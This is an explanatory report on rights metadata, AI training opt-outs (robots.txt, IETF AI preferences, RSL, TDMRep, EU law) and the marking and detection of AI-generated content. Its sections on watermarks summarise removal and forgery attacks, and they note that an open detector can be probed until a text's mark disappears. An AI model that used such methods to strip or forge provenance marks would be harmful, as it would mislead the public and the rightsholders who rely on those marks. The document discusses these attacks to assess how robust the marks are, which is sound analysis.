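The post describes weaknesses in scholarly publishing, music, entertainment and the visual arts, including missing or scattered metadata and poor reporting of how AI companies use content. For example, a publisher can license its books to a developer and then have no way to verify what the developer does with them. On the invented grid, this would be a tracing problem, and it could well be a case of an unused tool, since a licence can require the developer to keep and share records.

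The most unexpected finding is that when a journal retracts a scientific paper because its results were wrong, AI systems that used an earlier version may go on presenting those results as sound. None of the grid's six columns covers this. Even if the journal has identified the paper correctly, given permission for its use and been paid, a user can still get a false answer. Part of the solution is probably simple, because a system that looks up papers when it answers a question could first check each one for a retraction notice. A model trained on the paper is harder to correct. The developer would have to retrain it, remove the paper's influence by unlearning, or add a check on its answers. A mapping exercise is a good way to find such problems, provided that someone from scholarly publishing takes part and the grid can be extended.

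Voices raise a similar difficulty. Hetzscholdt describes a recording artist who consents to one use of her voice and later finds it reproduced elsewhere. The codes in the music row identify recordings and compositions. An ISNI identifies a creator's name, but not her voice or what she has agreed to. Hetzscholdt concludes more broadly that rights systems must increasingly deal with people as well as works, which seems right. If the network accepts this, a map organized only by type of work would omit performers' main concern.

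The post also makes fairly modest claims about what technology can do. It reports that participants repeatedly raised consent, legal authorization, commercial terms and human judgment. Its headline urges rightsholders to modernize their systems, but this is best read as the post's own advice.

### From the meeting to further work

WIPO said that interventions at the meeting could include questions and suggestions for future investigation. These interventions are the main public way for states to influence the network's topics, but the network's framework does not require members to answer questions or adopt suggestions. If a delegate asked the network to study tools for recording traditional songs, members could take up the request, postpone it or ignore it. A published list of suggestions and their outcomes would make this process much easier to follow.

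According to the Centre on Knowledge Governance, Tang told the Assemblies that WIPO would also report AIII's work to Member States and bring it into their discussions. WIPO has said it will form the Government Expert Group, where states can compare their national projects on AI and IP infrastructure. The group could fill a gap in the network's mapping of existing tools, since a network without officials may know little about state-run copyright registers.

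In November 2026, the map was not on the forum's main page, where WIPO still described the mapping exercise in the future tense. WIPO set up a website for the Annual Meeting with sections for the programme, documents and webcast. A recording or slides can show that the work is under way, but a copyright office needs the map's entries to choose a tool.

### How to judge the map

WIPO suggests the network might track its effectiveness by participation rates, number of outputs and member feedback. These are easy to collect, but they would not measure the quality of the map. For example, a network with excellent attendance could produce twenty reports without covering African publishing.

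Coverage is therefore the first thing to check, by industry and by region. An empty cell can mean either that members searched and found no tool or that none of them knew where to look, and the map should show which. A full cell can also mislead. The music industry in general has standard codes for recordings, but that is not much help to a village choir whose only recording is on somebody's phone.

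Each entry also needs at least a date, so that readers can judge whether to trust it. A watermark that passed every test in 2024 may fail against the editing tools of 2026, and a company can withdraw a product or change its terms without telling WIPO. WIPO's framework sets no schedule for reviewing the network's collection of technical papers.

Evidence of use is harder to obtain and probably more valuable. On a bare list, a format that a hundred companies use every day looks the same as one that nobody adopted. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, has a database of AI standards that offers a partial model. According to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, the database separates international standards from national ones, and both from technical reports, papers and guides. It also classifies entries by industry and has a place for links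 to implemented use cases. AIII could go further by asking for numbers for its map, such as the share of tracks reaching a streaming service last month that had a valid code. Tools will often be described by the companies that sell them, so a figure from a customer would be better evidence than the company's own.

Finally, the map should record disagreements by putting both answers in the same cell. For the logging of training files, it could give the developers' and rightsholders' cost estimates, with the assumptions behind each. The Chatham House Rule would prevent the map from naming the speakers, but it should be possible to indicate which industry each estimate came from. If the developers assumed that they would have to log every file again for each new model, and the rightsholders assumed that logging each file once was enough, an engineer could test which assumption was closer to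 the truth.

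## Identifying works and stating what AI may do with them

Most current opt-out tools rely on a website's instructions, which a developer can obey without knowing who owns the pictures on the site. But the person who runs the website often does not own the pictures, and the owner may have given different instructions elsewhere. To find the owner's instructions, the developer first has to know which work a file contains.

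### Codes for works, recordings, editions and people

A composition keeps one International Standard Musical Work Code however many people record it. Each recording, including a live version or a cover, gets its own International Standard Recording Code (ISRC).

An ISBN identifies one edition of a book, so the hardback, paperback and ebook of a novel have different numbers, and none identifies the novel itself. The book trade tried a code for the underlying text, but few publishers used it and the standard has lapsed. A novelist who wants to reserve AI rights by ISBN therefore has to list every edition and translation, and add new ones as they appear.

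People need identifying codes because two singers can share a name and one singer can use several. An ISNI is a sixteen-character code for a public identity, so a novelist who writes crime stories under a pseudonym can have a second one for that name. CMOs also use a separate number for the writers and publishers they pay.

ISBNs and ISNIs end in a check character, which software calculates from the other digits. For an ISBN, it multiplies the first twelve digits alternately by 1 and 3, adds the results, and chooses the thirteenth digit to bring the total to a multiple of ten. If someone mistypes any one digit, the total is no longer a multiple of ten, so software can reject the number at once. An ISRC has no check character, so a mistyped one may be a valid code for somebody else's recording.

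An ISRC does not show who currently owns a recording. A label with its own ISRC prefix assigns its own codes, and a recording keeps its code when the label sells it. A new distributor sometimes gives a recording a second code by mistake. To find the owner, a developer has to look up the code in a database, where the entry may be out of date.

### How DDEX messages carry rights data

WIPO lists DDEX, the music industry's message standard, among the existing systems that may hold lessons for AI. The singer's distributor sends a streaming service a message that groups her files, such as the recording and the cover picture, into a release, such as a single or an album. The message then sets out the deals. Each deal covers certain countries from a certain date, and one kind of service, such as paid subscription or free listening with advertisements.

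If the singer withdraws her song from Germany, her distributor sends an updated message and each service changes its records. The system can handle millions of songs because nobody has to read a contract or write an email.

Music publishers and CMOs use other DDEX messages to link recordings to compositions and to claim their shares. Suppose the singer wrote 60% of her song and a friend wrote 40%. If the friend's publisher claims 50%, the claims add up to 110%, and a streaming service cannot tell which claim is wrong. It will probably hold back at least the disputed money until the publishers agree.

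DDEX standardizes the format of these claims but leaves their accuracy to the companies that send them. A correctly formatted message can still contain a wrong share, and that error reaches every service faster than it would have on paper.

The bigger limit for AI is that DDEX messages pass between companies that already have a contract. A label that licenses its catalogue for training could deliver it in much the same way, with training terms in place of streaming terms, and the developer would receive files with their codes intact. But a developer gets no message when its crawler (a program that collects web pages automatically) finds the singer's song on a fan's website.

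### Recognizing a file that has lost its codes

The developer can still try fingerprinting. Systems differ, but the method that the song-recognition app Shazam made famous works roughly like this:

1. The software converts the audio to a standard form, so that file format and volume make little difference.
2. It works out how loud each pitch is at each moment.
3. It keeps only the strongest peaks, because these tend to survive compression and background noise.
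4. It turns pairs of nearby peaks into short codes, each made from two pitches and the time between them.
5. It looks these codes up in a database of known recordings and checks whether the matches line up in time.

The last step removes most of the chance matches. If the fan's clip starts 40 seconds into the song, every genuine match occurs 40 seconds later in the song than in the clip, whereas the gap varies among chance matches.

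Fingerprinting can only recognize recordings already in the database, so an unreleased home demo will normally produce no match. Large changes of speed or pitch can also prevent a match, although some systems allow for them. A cover version is a new recording, so ordinary fingerprinting will usually miss it, even though the same people own the composition and are owed part of the money.

A related approach is to compute a standard code from the content itself. The International Standard Content Code (ISCC), which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2024, does this for text, images, audio and video. Anyone with the file and the free software can calculate its ISCC without applying for one, and two companies can compare codes without showing each other their files. One part of the code changes completely if a single bit of the file changes, which makes it good for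 finding exact copies. Other parts change only slightly when somebody resizes a picture or saves it in another format, so similar files get similar codes.

Matching pictures by similarity produces more false matches as collections grow. Suppose a registry treats two pictures as the same when their 64-bit codes differ in at most 8 places. If the codes of unrelated pictures were random, two of them would match by accident about once in 3.6 billion comparisons. A developer who checks a billion pictures against a registry of 100 million makes 100 million billion comparisons, and would get roughly 28 million false matches. Real pictures produce more than random codes would, because many unrelated pictures look alike, such as photos of sunsets. Longer codes reduce the problem. A stricter threshold does too, but then the registry misses more altered copies.

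An ISCC also identifies only the content. A photographer and someone who stole the photo would get the same code from the same file, so someone still has to link the code to the rightful owner.

### A million music files

Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 music files without codes and wants to know who owns them. With invented success rates, the search might go like this:

| Step | Success rate | Files remaining | Files lost at this step |
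|---|---|---|---|
| Match the file to a recording | 98% | 980,000 | 20,000 |
| Link the recording to the right composition | 90% | 882,000 | 98,000 |
| Find ownership shares that add up to 100% | 95% | 837,900 | 44,100 |

The developer can fully resolve about 838,000 files. The steps together lose 162,100 files, although each step has a respectable success rate on its own. Of those losses, 60% occur at the step from the recording to the composition.

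At these rates, better fingerprinting would help fairly little. Perfect recognition would get 20,000 more files through the first step, but only 17,100 of them would get through the other two. Raising the composition link rate from 90% to 95% would get 46,550 more files through all three steps, and would take clerical work on databases rather than a new recognition algorithm.

The table does not count incorrect matches. If one match in 200 points to the wrong recording, 4,900 of the 980,000 matched files carry the wrong owner's name, and the developer has no reason to suspect them. Songs by amateurs, or from countries with sparse databases, will probably be over-represented among the lost files, so their owners would be the hardest to ask for permission and to pay.

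A developer who knows the owners still needs their permission. Suppose each song has one owner of the recording and three of the composition, and each of the four says yes 90% of the time, independently of the others. All four would agree for about 66% of songs. The developer would have roughly 550,000 usable files out of the original million.

### The EU rule behind opt-outs

Because asking every owner for permission is so laborious, some legislators instead require owners who object to opt out. Under Article 4 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for text and data mining, including for commercial purposes, unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved that use in an appropriate manner, such as by machine-readable means for material online. A developer who wants to copy a reserved work needs a licence or another exception. Article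 3, for example, covers text and data mining for scientific research by research organizations and cultural heritage institutions, and rightsholders cannot opt out of it.

Article 53(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act adds a duty for companies that offer general-purpose AI models to identify and comply with these reservations, according to *European Commission launches stakeholder consultation on AI Act opt-out protocols* by CEPIC, which represents picture agencies. The duty applies to any provider that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the training took place, according to W3C's *TDM Reservation Protocol*, a page about one of the opt-out tools. On paper, therefore, an American developer cannot avoid the duty just by training its model in the United States.

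Lawyers have long argued about whether training a generative model counts as text and data mining. On 3 November 2026, Szpunar (2026), an adviser to the EU's highest court, said in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that the mining exception generally covers training. The case is a claim by Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, against Google over its Gemini chatbot. However, Szpunar called some of his views on training provisional, and he thought the court should not answer the training questions because there was no evidence that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. The judges are not bound by his opinion and will rule later, according to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2026).

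If they agree with him, the opt-out becomes the main legal tool for rightsholders who want to keep their work out of commercial training in the EU. Its effect then depends largely on what "machine-readable" means. In Germany, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that compiles datasets of links to images, for copying one of his pictures from a stock agency's website. The agency's terms prohibited automated use in ordinary English. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeal court held that this was not machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when LAION made the copy. In *AI and copyright*, González Otero describes a shift from "machine-readable" to "machine-actionable", meaning that a program must be able to act on the reservation as well as read it. Current language models can read terms of service easily, so a court might decide differently about a copy made in 2026.

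### Signals tied to a web location

The oldest signal is robots.txt, a text file at the top level of a website that lists the pages crawlers should not visit. It dates from 1994, when the main worry was crawlers overloading small servers. Each group of instructions applies to a named crawler or, if marked with an asterisk, to all crawlers without a group of their own. A publisher who wants to stay in search engines but out of AI training has to name every AI crawler separately and keep the list up to date.

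On 30 October 2026, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic proposed a shortcut, a single name that stands for AI training in general. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, reproduced Kelley's example:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

These lines reserve the whole site except the press kit. An asterisk group does not match the new name, so a site with a general block must still add these lines to state the shared preference.

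Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI backed the proposal. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that Anthropic had begun to support it, that OpenAI would follow "in the coming months" and Google in 2027, and that Meta had made no commitment. Companies will also interpret the same lines differently. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that Google will also apply them to grounding, in which a chatbot looks up web pages while it composes an answer. Microsoft offers a separate setting for grounding and will retire two older opt-outs, NoArchive and NoCache. Rijo and Sasson give the retirement date as 1 March 2027, but Abu-Fadel gives 1 February, so publishers who rely on the older opt-outs should probably switch by January.

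The proposal went to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, but it has no official standing there. Cooper (2026) points out in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that anybody can submit such a draft, and more than 1,000 arrive each year. She thinks the proposal may still become the standard in practice if the largest companies obey it. Alex Springer of SPUR, a publishers' standards coalition, told reporters that backing a draft before the review was "the antithesis" of the standards process. His objection is reasonable, but publishers had already waited almost two years for the formal version.

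That version comes from the IETF's AI Preferences working group. The group's *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines two uses. "AI model training" means using an item to change the learned parameters of a model that generates content. "Search" means selecting items and directing users to them, with a link and no generated summaries. A site can allow or disallow either use, and if it does neither, its preference is unknown. The group's second document, *AI Preference Attachment* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026), explains how to add a preference, such as `Content-Usage: train-ai=n`, to a robots.txt file or to the response a server sends with a single file. If a publisher types "Train-AI" with capitals, the software cannot parse the line, and the preference stays unknown.

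Progress has been slow. IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* lists August 2026 as the group's target for having both documents ready as proposed standards. According to IETF meeting notes, a final review failed to reach consensus, and the chairs then cut back the contentious terms. The drafts of 19 August missed the target, since Keller and Thomson warned that the contents of their draft still did not reflect consensus.

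The largest gap is grounding, as when a chatbot fetches a news article and rewrites it for a user. This is neither training a model nor offering search in the group's sense, and Cooper reports that members are still arguing over how to define such uses. Szpunar thought this use could infringe press publishers' rights, so publishers lack an agreed signal for the AI use that may now give them their best legal claim.

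The RSL Technical Steering Committee's *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0 Specification* (2025) defines separate terms for training, input to an AI model, inclusion in an AI index, and search. Its editors include people from Yahoo, Condé Nast and the network company Fastly. A publisher writes a licence file and adds a line to robots.txt that points to it. The file can also set conditions, such as a fee for each visit or a visible credit with a link. If two rules conflict, the one that covers the narrower set of pages applies, and a ban overrides a permission for the same set.

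The RSL Technical Steering Committee (2025) counted more than 1,500 organizations that endorse RSL, including The Associated Press and The Guardian. But endorsing RSL requires almost nothing of a publisher, and RSL works only if AI developers read the files and accept the terms.

The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) is narrower and targets the EU rule. Its main element is a flag that a publisher sets to 1 to reserve text and data mining, and an optional policy file can state licence terms. The flag can go in a special file, in the server's responses or in a page's code. *Copyright & AI*, a technology-industry blog post from the Disruptive Competition Project, objects that French publishers created TDMRep through a W3C community group, that it is not an official W3C standard, and that it can contradict robots.txt. A site might reserve all mining with the flag while its robots.txt admits OpenAI's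 crawler. The contradiction is real, but Keller and Thomson suggest a simple solution, which is to follow the most restrictive preference.

### One photograph on two websites

A photographer posts a picture of a heron on her own website and uses the site's robots.txt file to opt out of AI training. A birdwatching blog with no instructions about AI copies the picture. A training crawler skips the photographer's site as instructed, then takes the picture from the blog. The developer gets the photograph even though its crawler followed every instruction it found.

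Following the most restrictive preference would protect her if the developer knew that the two files show the same heron. But the crawler skipped her site, as she asked, so the developer has no copy of the original to compare with the blog's and knows less about what she has reserved.

The location signal can fail even on her own site, because many websites store their images at a separate address and a robots.txt file covers only the address where it sits. TheDropTimes' *Drupal AI Training Controls and Content Rights Gaps* (2026), an article about a widely used publishing system, reported that media addresses and redirects complicate things for publishers who want to state AI preferences.

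A location signal can also reserve too much. If the blog blocks training on all its pages, it also blocks training on the nineteenth-century engravings it reproduces, which are in the public domain. Keller and Thomson warn that a preference in robots.txt shows only that it came from the server, not whether the site's operator owns the content, represents the owner or is guessing.

It is unclear whether EU law extends her reservation to the blog's copy. She can argue that she reserved the use of the photograph wherever it appears, and that the blog may never have had the right to post it. The developer can reply that a reservation is hardly machine-readable if no crawler could find it at the blog's address. Better tools could make this argument less important, but only if they connect the blog's copy to her.

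### Signals tied to the work

She could put the reservation inside the image file. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* lists several systems that allow this, including IPTC PLUS (a set of metadata fields for pictures) and C2PA's signed provenance records. If the blog copies the file intact, the copy will also contain her reservation.

Metadata often won't be intact. The Disruptive Competition Project, a blog backed by technology companies, argues that websites routinely strip metadata when they compress images, that anyone can alter it, and that it goes out of date when the rights change hands. Those companies would rather not have to check every file, but the objections are mostly correct. They apply less to signed records because software can detect alterations to those, though a website can still remove them.

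A registry works even when a copy of a work has been stripped of its metadata. The photographer computes a fingerprint or an ISCC from her picture and registers it with her reservation. The developer computes the same kind of code from the blog's copy, looks it up, and finds her instructions. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) proposes a standard for opt-outs and an EU registry of them.

The registry would need some way to check claims. If the blogger registers the heron picture first and allows training, the developer finds a permission from someone who had no right to give it. Checking identities would help a little, but it would not show who took the picture. Requiring documents for each work would exclude many amateurs. It would take less work to accept claims without proof, show conflicts publicly, let people challenge claims, and apply the more restrictive instruction in the meantime.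 This would protect the photographer, but it would also let a prankster block AI use of public-domain paintings until somebody complained.

### The unfinished EU list

Developers can't support every possible signal, and the European Commission has been trying to agree on a list of those they should obey. Signatories of a voluntary Code of Practice, including most of the largest American and European model companies, have already committed to follow robots.txt. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on guidance on machine-readable opt-out protocols*, they have also committed to obey opt-out protocols that European or international standards bodies adopt. The Commission's list would add other protocols that are generally agreed on. The Commission took comments until 23 January 2026. CADE Project's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright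 opt-out protocols under the AI Act* describes a plan to publish the list after workshops and review it at least every two years.

The Disruptive Competition Project reports that participants disagreed at the first workshop in June, and that the Commission postponed the second. The Project considers none of the seven candidates suitable and wants the Commission to wait for the IETF. It also complains that the Commission kept technology trade associations out of the workshops, so this is one side's account. But Creative Commons, which has different interests, also wrote on 19 October that there was no agreed standard. By then the Commission had opened another, broader consultation on copyright, which covered AI and ran until 3 November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026).

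Because of the delay, a small publisher does not know which signal to install, and a developer does not know which ones a court will expect it to have read. The safest choice for the publisher is to use several signals and make sure they agree, which is easy for a newspaper with a web team but hard for a writer with a free blog.

### Stopping crawlers at the door

A website can also refuse to send the file, but its server first has to recognize the crawler. Most crawlers send a name with each request, but any program can use the name Googlebot or imitate an ordinary browser. A server can check whether the request comes from one of the internet addresses that the crawler's operator publishes. In a newer method, the crawler signs its requests with a secret key, and the server checks the signature against a public key. Both methods help to confirm the identity of crawlers that identify themselves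 truthfully. A scraper that hides behind household internet connections will use neither, so the server has to detect it by its behaviour, such as how fast it requests pages.

Once the server has recognized a crawler, it can block it, slow it down or ask for payment. The web has had a "payment required" response, number 402, since the 1990s, but hardly anybody used it. A site that uses RSL can send this response with a link to the licence, and an optional extension lets the site check whether a crawler has a licence. There is some demand for paid access. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026) reported in November that Yahoo had become the first company to take a collective licence for content used in AI search.

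Blocking also has drawbacks. Microsoft warns that publishers who refuse grounding may become less visible in its AI products. Creative Commons wants better identification of crawlers, but with safeguards for privacy and the public interest. This seems sensible, because a university's small research crawler can look much like a commercial scraper, and a site that admits only well-known crawlers would block it.

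A block may also strengthen a publisher's legal position. Szpunar advised that a chatbot can infringe the press publishers' right by copying an article it reached unlawfully, in particular by getting round an effective barrier such as a paywall. An answer can also infringe if it reuses the article's form of expression so recognizably that readers no longer need the original. Like Company's site had no paywall, and *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Szpunar doubted whether the company's one example met the test. He also rejected Google's argument that publishers silently license articles by leaving them open. It is unclear whether a line in robots.txt would count as an effective barrier, but it probably would not, since a crawler can ignore it.

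Evidence on compliance is poor. The tracking firm ScalePost counted roughly a billion requests from the crawlers of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI across more than 50 publisher properties over 30 days in autumn 2026. Abu-Fadel reported that 0.15% of them were for robots.txt, which is about 1.5 million requests, or up to 1,000 a day for each property. A crawler needs to fetch the file only about once a day for each site, so these crawlers fetched it more than often enough to know the rules, but the figures don't show whether they followed them.

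To measure compliance, a publisher would have to check each request against the rules in force at the time and count those for forbidden pages. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI crawlers, did something similar and reported that about 13% of AI bot requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% at the end of 2024. TollBit has a commercial interest in the problem, and its figures are old for this field. Some of the requests may come from chatbots fetching a page at a user's request, and some companies argue that robots.txt does not apply to those. The true rate could also be higher, because such counts miss scrapers that pass as human readers.

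### Copies already taken

Keller and Thomson state that preferences are not a security mechanism and that recipients can choose whether to follow them. A contract or law can require recipients to comply. Where neither applies, a photographer may be unable to enforce a reservation that a developer ignored.

A company that obeys every signal can still get the photograph from someone who did not. Paul Bannister of Raptive, which represents online publishers, called the new training opt-out "window dressing", partly because its backers have not promised to stop buying material from third-party scrapers or using Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. He still thought it worth having as one more control. A promise about purchased data would probably protect publishers more than another line in robots.txt, but developers would need to know where each purchased file came from.

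Signals also come too late for much of the web. If the photographer adds the new lines in November 2026, she may keep her heron picture out of the next crawl, but they do not affect a dataset that somebody downloaded in 2023. RSL requires companies that rely on a licence file to check it again after 30 days, unless the publisher sets another period. A developer can learn from this check that she has changed her mind and delete its copy of the picture, but the models it has already trained would not change unless it used retraining or unlearning.

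## Marking and detecting AI-generated material

WIPO's example topics for the network also include the labelling of AI-generated works and the provenance of original ones. A streaming service or CMO that treats AI-generated work differently needs to know how much of a work AI made, and needs a way to find out when nobody discloses this.

### Degrees of AI involvement

Suppose a songwriter writes a song's words and tune, has a model sing them in an invented voice, and mixes the recording herself. If her distributor asks only whether the song is AI-generated, answering either yes or no would be misleading, because only part of the recording is.

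| Contribution | Made by | The label "AI-generated" is | The label "human-made" is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and tune | Songwriter | Wrong | Right |
| Vocals | Model | Right | Wrong |
| Mix | Songwriter | Wrong | Right |

If she answers yes, a CMO that pays only for human compositions might withhold royalties she has earned. If she answers no, listeners and the jury of a singing prize will think a person is singing.

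Asking about each role separately solves most of this. Spotify began showing AI credits in a beta test on 16 April 2026, with DistroKid as the first distributor, according to We Rave You's *Spotify is now showing AI credits in song info* (2026). The information travels in DDEX messages, so nobody had to build a new system. Spotify attaches each credit to one contributor in one role, so the song above could have an AI vocalist and a human lyricist.

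Distributors can send an AI credit only for a role that AI performed entirely. If a songwriter sang the verses and a model added the harmonies, the vocals might get no AI credit. Disclosure is optional, so a track without AI credits may still be largely AI-generated. Apple Music's tags also rely on self-reporting, according to Industry Folks' *Spotify Adds AI Tags in Song Credits*.

Labels also have to keep their meaning when a work moves between industries. The law firm Venable (2026) argues that terms such as "AI-assisted" need to mean the same thing in every tool and organization that handles them. IPTC already has separate codes for AI-generated images and for composites with AI-generated parts. Neither code can list musical roles, so converting the song's credits into them would lose that detail. The network's taxonomy focus group could at least reduce such losses if it agrees on common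 terms.

Few people would want a label on a letter because software corrected its spelling. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the output, but Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* lists exceptions for systems that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the input. According to Covington's summary, the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 gave spellchecking, noise reduction and minor colour adjustments as examples of exempt edits, and translations, summaries, face alteration and the removal of objects from pictures as examples that needed a mark. The final guidelines, adopted in July, still treat spelling and grammar correction as standard editing.

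In these examples, whether a change needs a mark depends more on its kind than on its size. Correcting 300 spelling mistakes in a novel needs no mark, but removing one stranger from the edge of a holiday photo does. This seems reasonable, because the edited photo is misleading about who was there.

### Signed provenance records

For an AI-generated picture, a provenance record under the C2PA standard works roughly like this:

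1. The image generator records what it did, for example that it created the picture with AI at 14:05.
2. It calculates a hash of the picture, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single pixel.
3. It signs the history and the hash together with a secret key. A certificate links the key to the company that runs the generator.
4. It attaches the signed record to the file.
5. If an artist later crops the picture in a program that supports C2PA, the program adds a signed record of its own that refers back to the first.
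6. Anyone with a checking tool can recalculate the hash, test the signatures and see whether the certificates come from a recognized issuer.

If someone alters the picture without updating the record, the hash no longer matches and the checking tool gives a warning. The record is also well suited to showing degrees of AI involvement, because each edit can have its own entry.

A valid signature proves who signed the record and that the file has not changed since, but not that the recorded history is true. A camera that signs its photos will also sign a photo of a screen showing an AI-generated picture. Someone who steals a company's key can sign false records in its name until the issuer withdraws the certificate.

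Losing the record is a much more common problem than forging it. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists format conversion, re-saving and screenshots among the ways a file can lose its record. Every website that handles the file has to keep the record and then show it to users. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a C2PA record to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers the video was artificial, and it did so in the description, where few people look. The test used a single video, and some platforms may have improved since, but the standard had already been available for years.

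A missing record therefore means very little, especially since most files never had one. One remedy is to keep a copy of the record in a database and hide a reference number in the picture as a watermark. A checking tool can then find the record even after a website has stripped it from the file, as long as somebody maintains the database.

### Watermarks in images and sound

A watermark is part of the content, so it normally survives when a website removes the metadata. Many recent image watermarks use two neural networks that developers train together:

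1. The first network takes a picture and a short message, such as a code number, and makes tiny changes all over the picture.
2. The training software damages the result by compressing, cropping or blurring it.
3. The second network tries to read the message from the damaged copy.
4. The software adjusts both networks, and repeats the process until the second network can usually read the message and people cannot see the changes.

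Audio watermarks work in a similar way. The changes are too quiet to hear, often because louder sounds cover them. The message repeats throughout the recording, so a short clip is enough to detect it.

The songwriter's AI vocals could carry such a watermark when they leave the generator. She then adds guitars and echo, and her distributor compresses the file. A good watermark may survive these changes, but a simple detector will report only that the track contains some AI-generated sound. If a streaming service turned this report into an "AI-generated" label, the label would again be misleading. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU rules, allows detectors to report how much of a file is AI-generated and which parts, which would help here.

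Wen and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI models?*, tested nine audio watermarks against 22 kinds of removal attack in 109 configurations. Some attacks were ordinary distortions, and others used AI to process the sound. None of the watermarks withstood every configuration. This is a demanding standard, because failing in a single configuration counts as failure, and some attacks would make a song unpleasant to listen to.

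Results for images are more worrying. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) presents a watermark-removal attack that needs neither access to the detector nor knowledge of how the watermark works. After the attack, the detection rate for the most resistant type of watermark tested was at most 43%. Most people who share a picture will never attempt such an attack, so watermarks can still identify a lot of AI-generated material, but they are much less reliable against a fraudster with some technical skill.

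Somebody can also copy an AI generator's watermark onto a genuine photograph. A detector may then report the photograph as artificial, and a politician embarrassed by the photograph could use the report to dismiss it. A rival could also copy a watermark onto a human singer's recording. Companies that sign the Code have to test their marks against copying as well as removal.

### Watermarks in text

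Plain text on a web page has no pixels to adjust and nowhere to keep metadata. A text watermark therefore uses the choice of words. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at many points several tokens would do equally well. Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a method that works like this:

1. A secret key and the preceding token determine a random-looking division of the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half. The division changes from one position to the next.
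2. The model raises the scores of the green tokens slightly and then picks a token as usual. If only a red token makes sense, the model will still pick it.
3. A detector with the key reconstructs the division at each position and counts the green tokens.

Someone who writes without the key will hit the green half about 50% of the time. In a text of 200 tokens, the expected number of green tokens is 100, and the standard deviation, which measures the usual spread around that number, is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = √50, or about 7.07. Suppose the detector counts 130 green tokens. Its test score is

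z = (130 − 100) / √50 ≈ 4.24

so the count is 4.24 standard deviations above what chance would produce. An unmarked text would score this high only about once in 90,000 times. The calculation assumes that the tokens behave like independent coin tosses, so a detector has to avoid counting the same repeated phrase again and again.

Marked text is much harder to detect when it is short. A 50-token text with the same 65% share of green tokens scores only 2.12, which about one in 60 unmarked texts would also reach. Editing has a similar effect. If a person replaces half of the 200 tokens, the expected number of green tokens falls from 130 to 115 and the score again drops to 2.12, while replacing all of them removes the mark.

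Claude's watermark uses a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). Some early accounts, including one by United Nations University, had guessed that it favoured a green list of tokens. In SynthID-Text, the model draws several candidate tokens with their normal probabilities, then chooses one using scores based on a key. Averaged over many keys, each token keeps its normal chance of appearing. The detector checks whether the text fits the key better than expected by chance. Google compared users' ratings of marked and unmarked Gemini answers and found no statistically significant difference.

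Any such watermark depends on the model having more than one suitable next word. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica". Factual text and computer code offer fewer choices of word, so they carry a weaker signal than a story of the same length.

The same limit applies to proofreading. This partly answers *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026), which argued that the watermark marks grammar fixes even though EU law exempts them. If a model corrects 12 tokens of a 1,000-token email and copies the rest, and all 12 corrections are green, the expected green count rises from 500 to 506, for a score of 6/√250, or about 0.38. No sensible detector would flag the email at that score. Anthropic made the same point, without the calculation, the day after Stan's article.

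Stan's concern is stronger for heavier editing, because the watermark does not show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. A novel translated by Claude also gets a full watermark, because Claude chooses every word of the translation. A detector that labeled it "AI-written" would be unfair to the novelist.

Watermarking depends on the developer. If a company publishes a model for anyone to run, users can leave out the watermarking step. Anthropic also warns that one older model, Sonnet 4.6, may not mark its text reliably if a user changes the settings that control how it picks tokens.

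Developers also have to decide who may use the detector. If it is open to everyone, people who want to hide AI use can check their edits against it until the mark disappears, but if access is too limited, a magazine editor has no way to check a submission. Anthropic has opened its text detector only to eligible organizations, such as regulators, news media and independent researchers, and to businesses that have to check their own marks, though it plans to widen access.

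### Classifiers for unmarked content

A classifier is meant to recognize AI-generated content without relying on a mark. Its developer collects human-made and AI-generated examples and trains a program to tell them apart, using clues such as phrases that generators use often in text or faint traces they leave in sound. The program gives each new item a score and flags those above a threshold the user chooses. A lower threshold catches more AI-generated items but also flags more human-made ones.

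A classifier can detect AI-generated material without cooperation from the AI's developer, which is a great advantage for a streaming service that receives unlabelled files. But the classifier learns from the generators that existed when it was trained, and a new generator may leave different traces.

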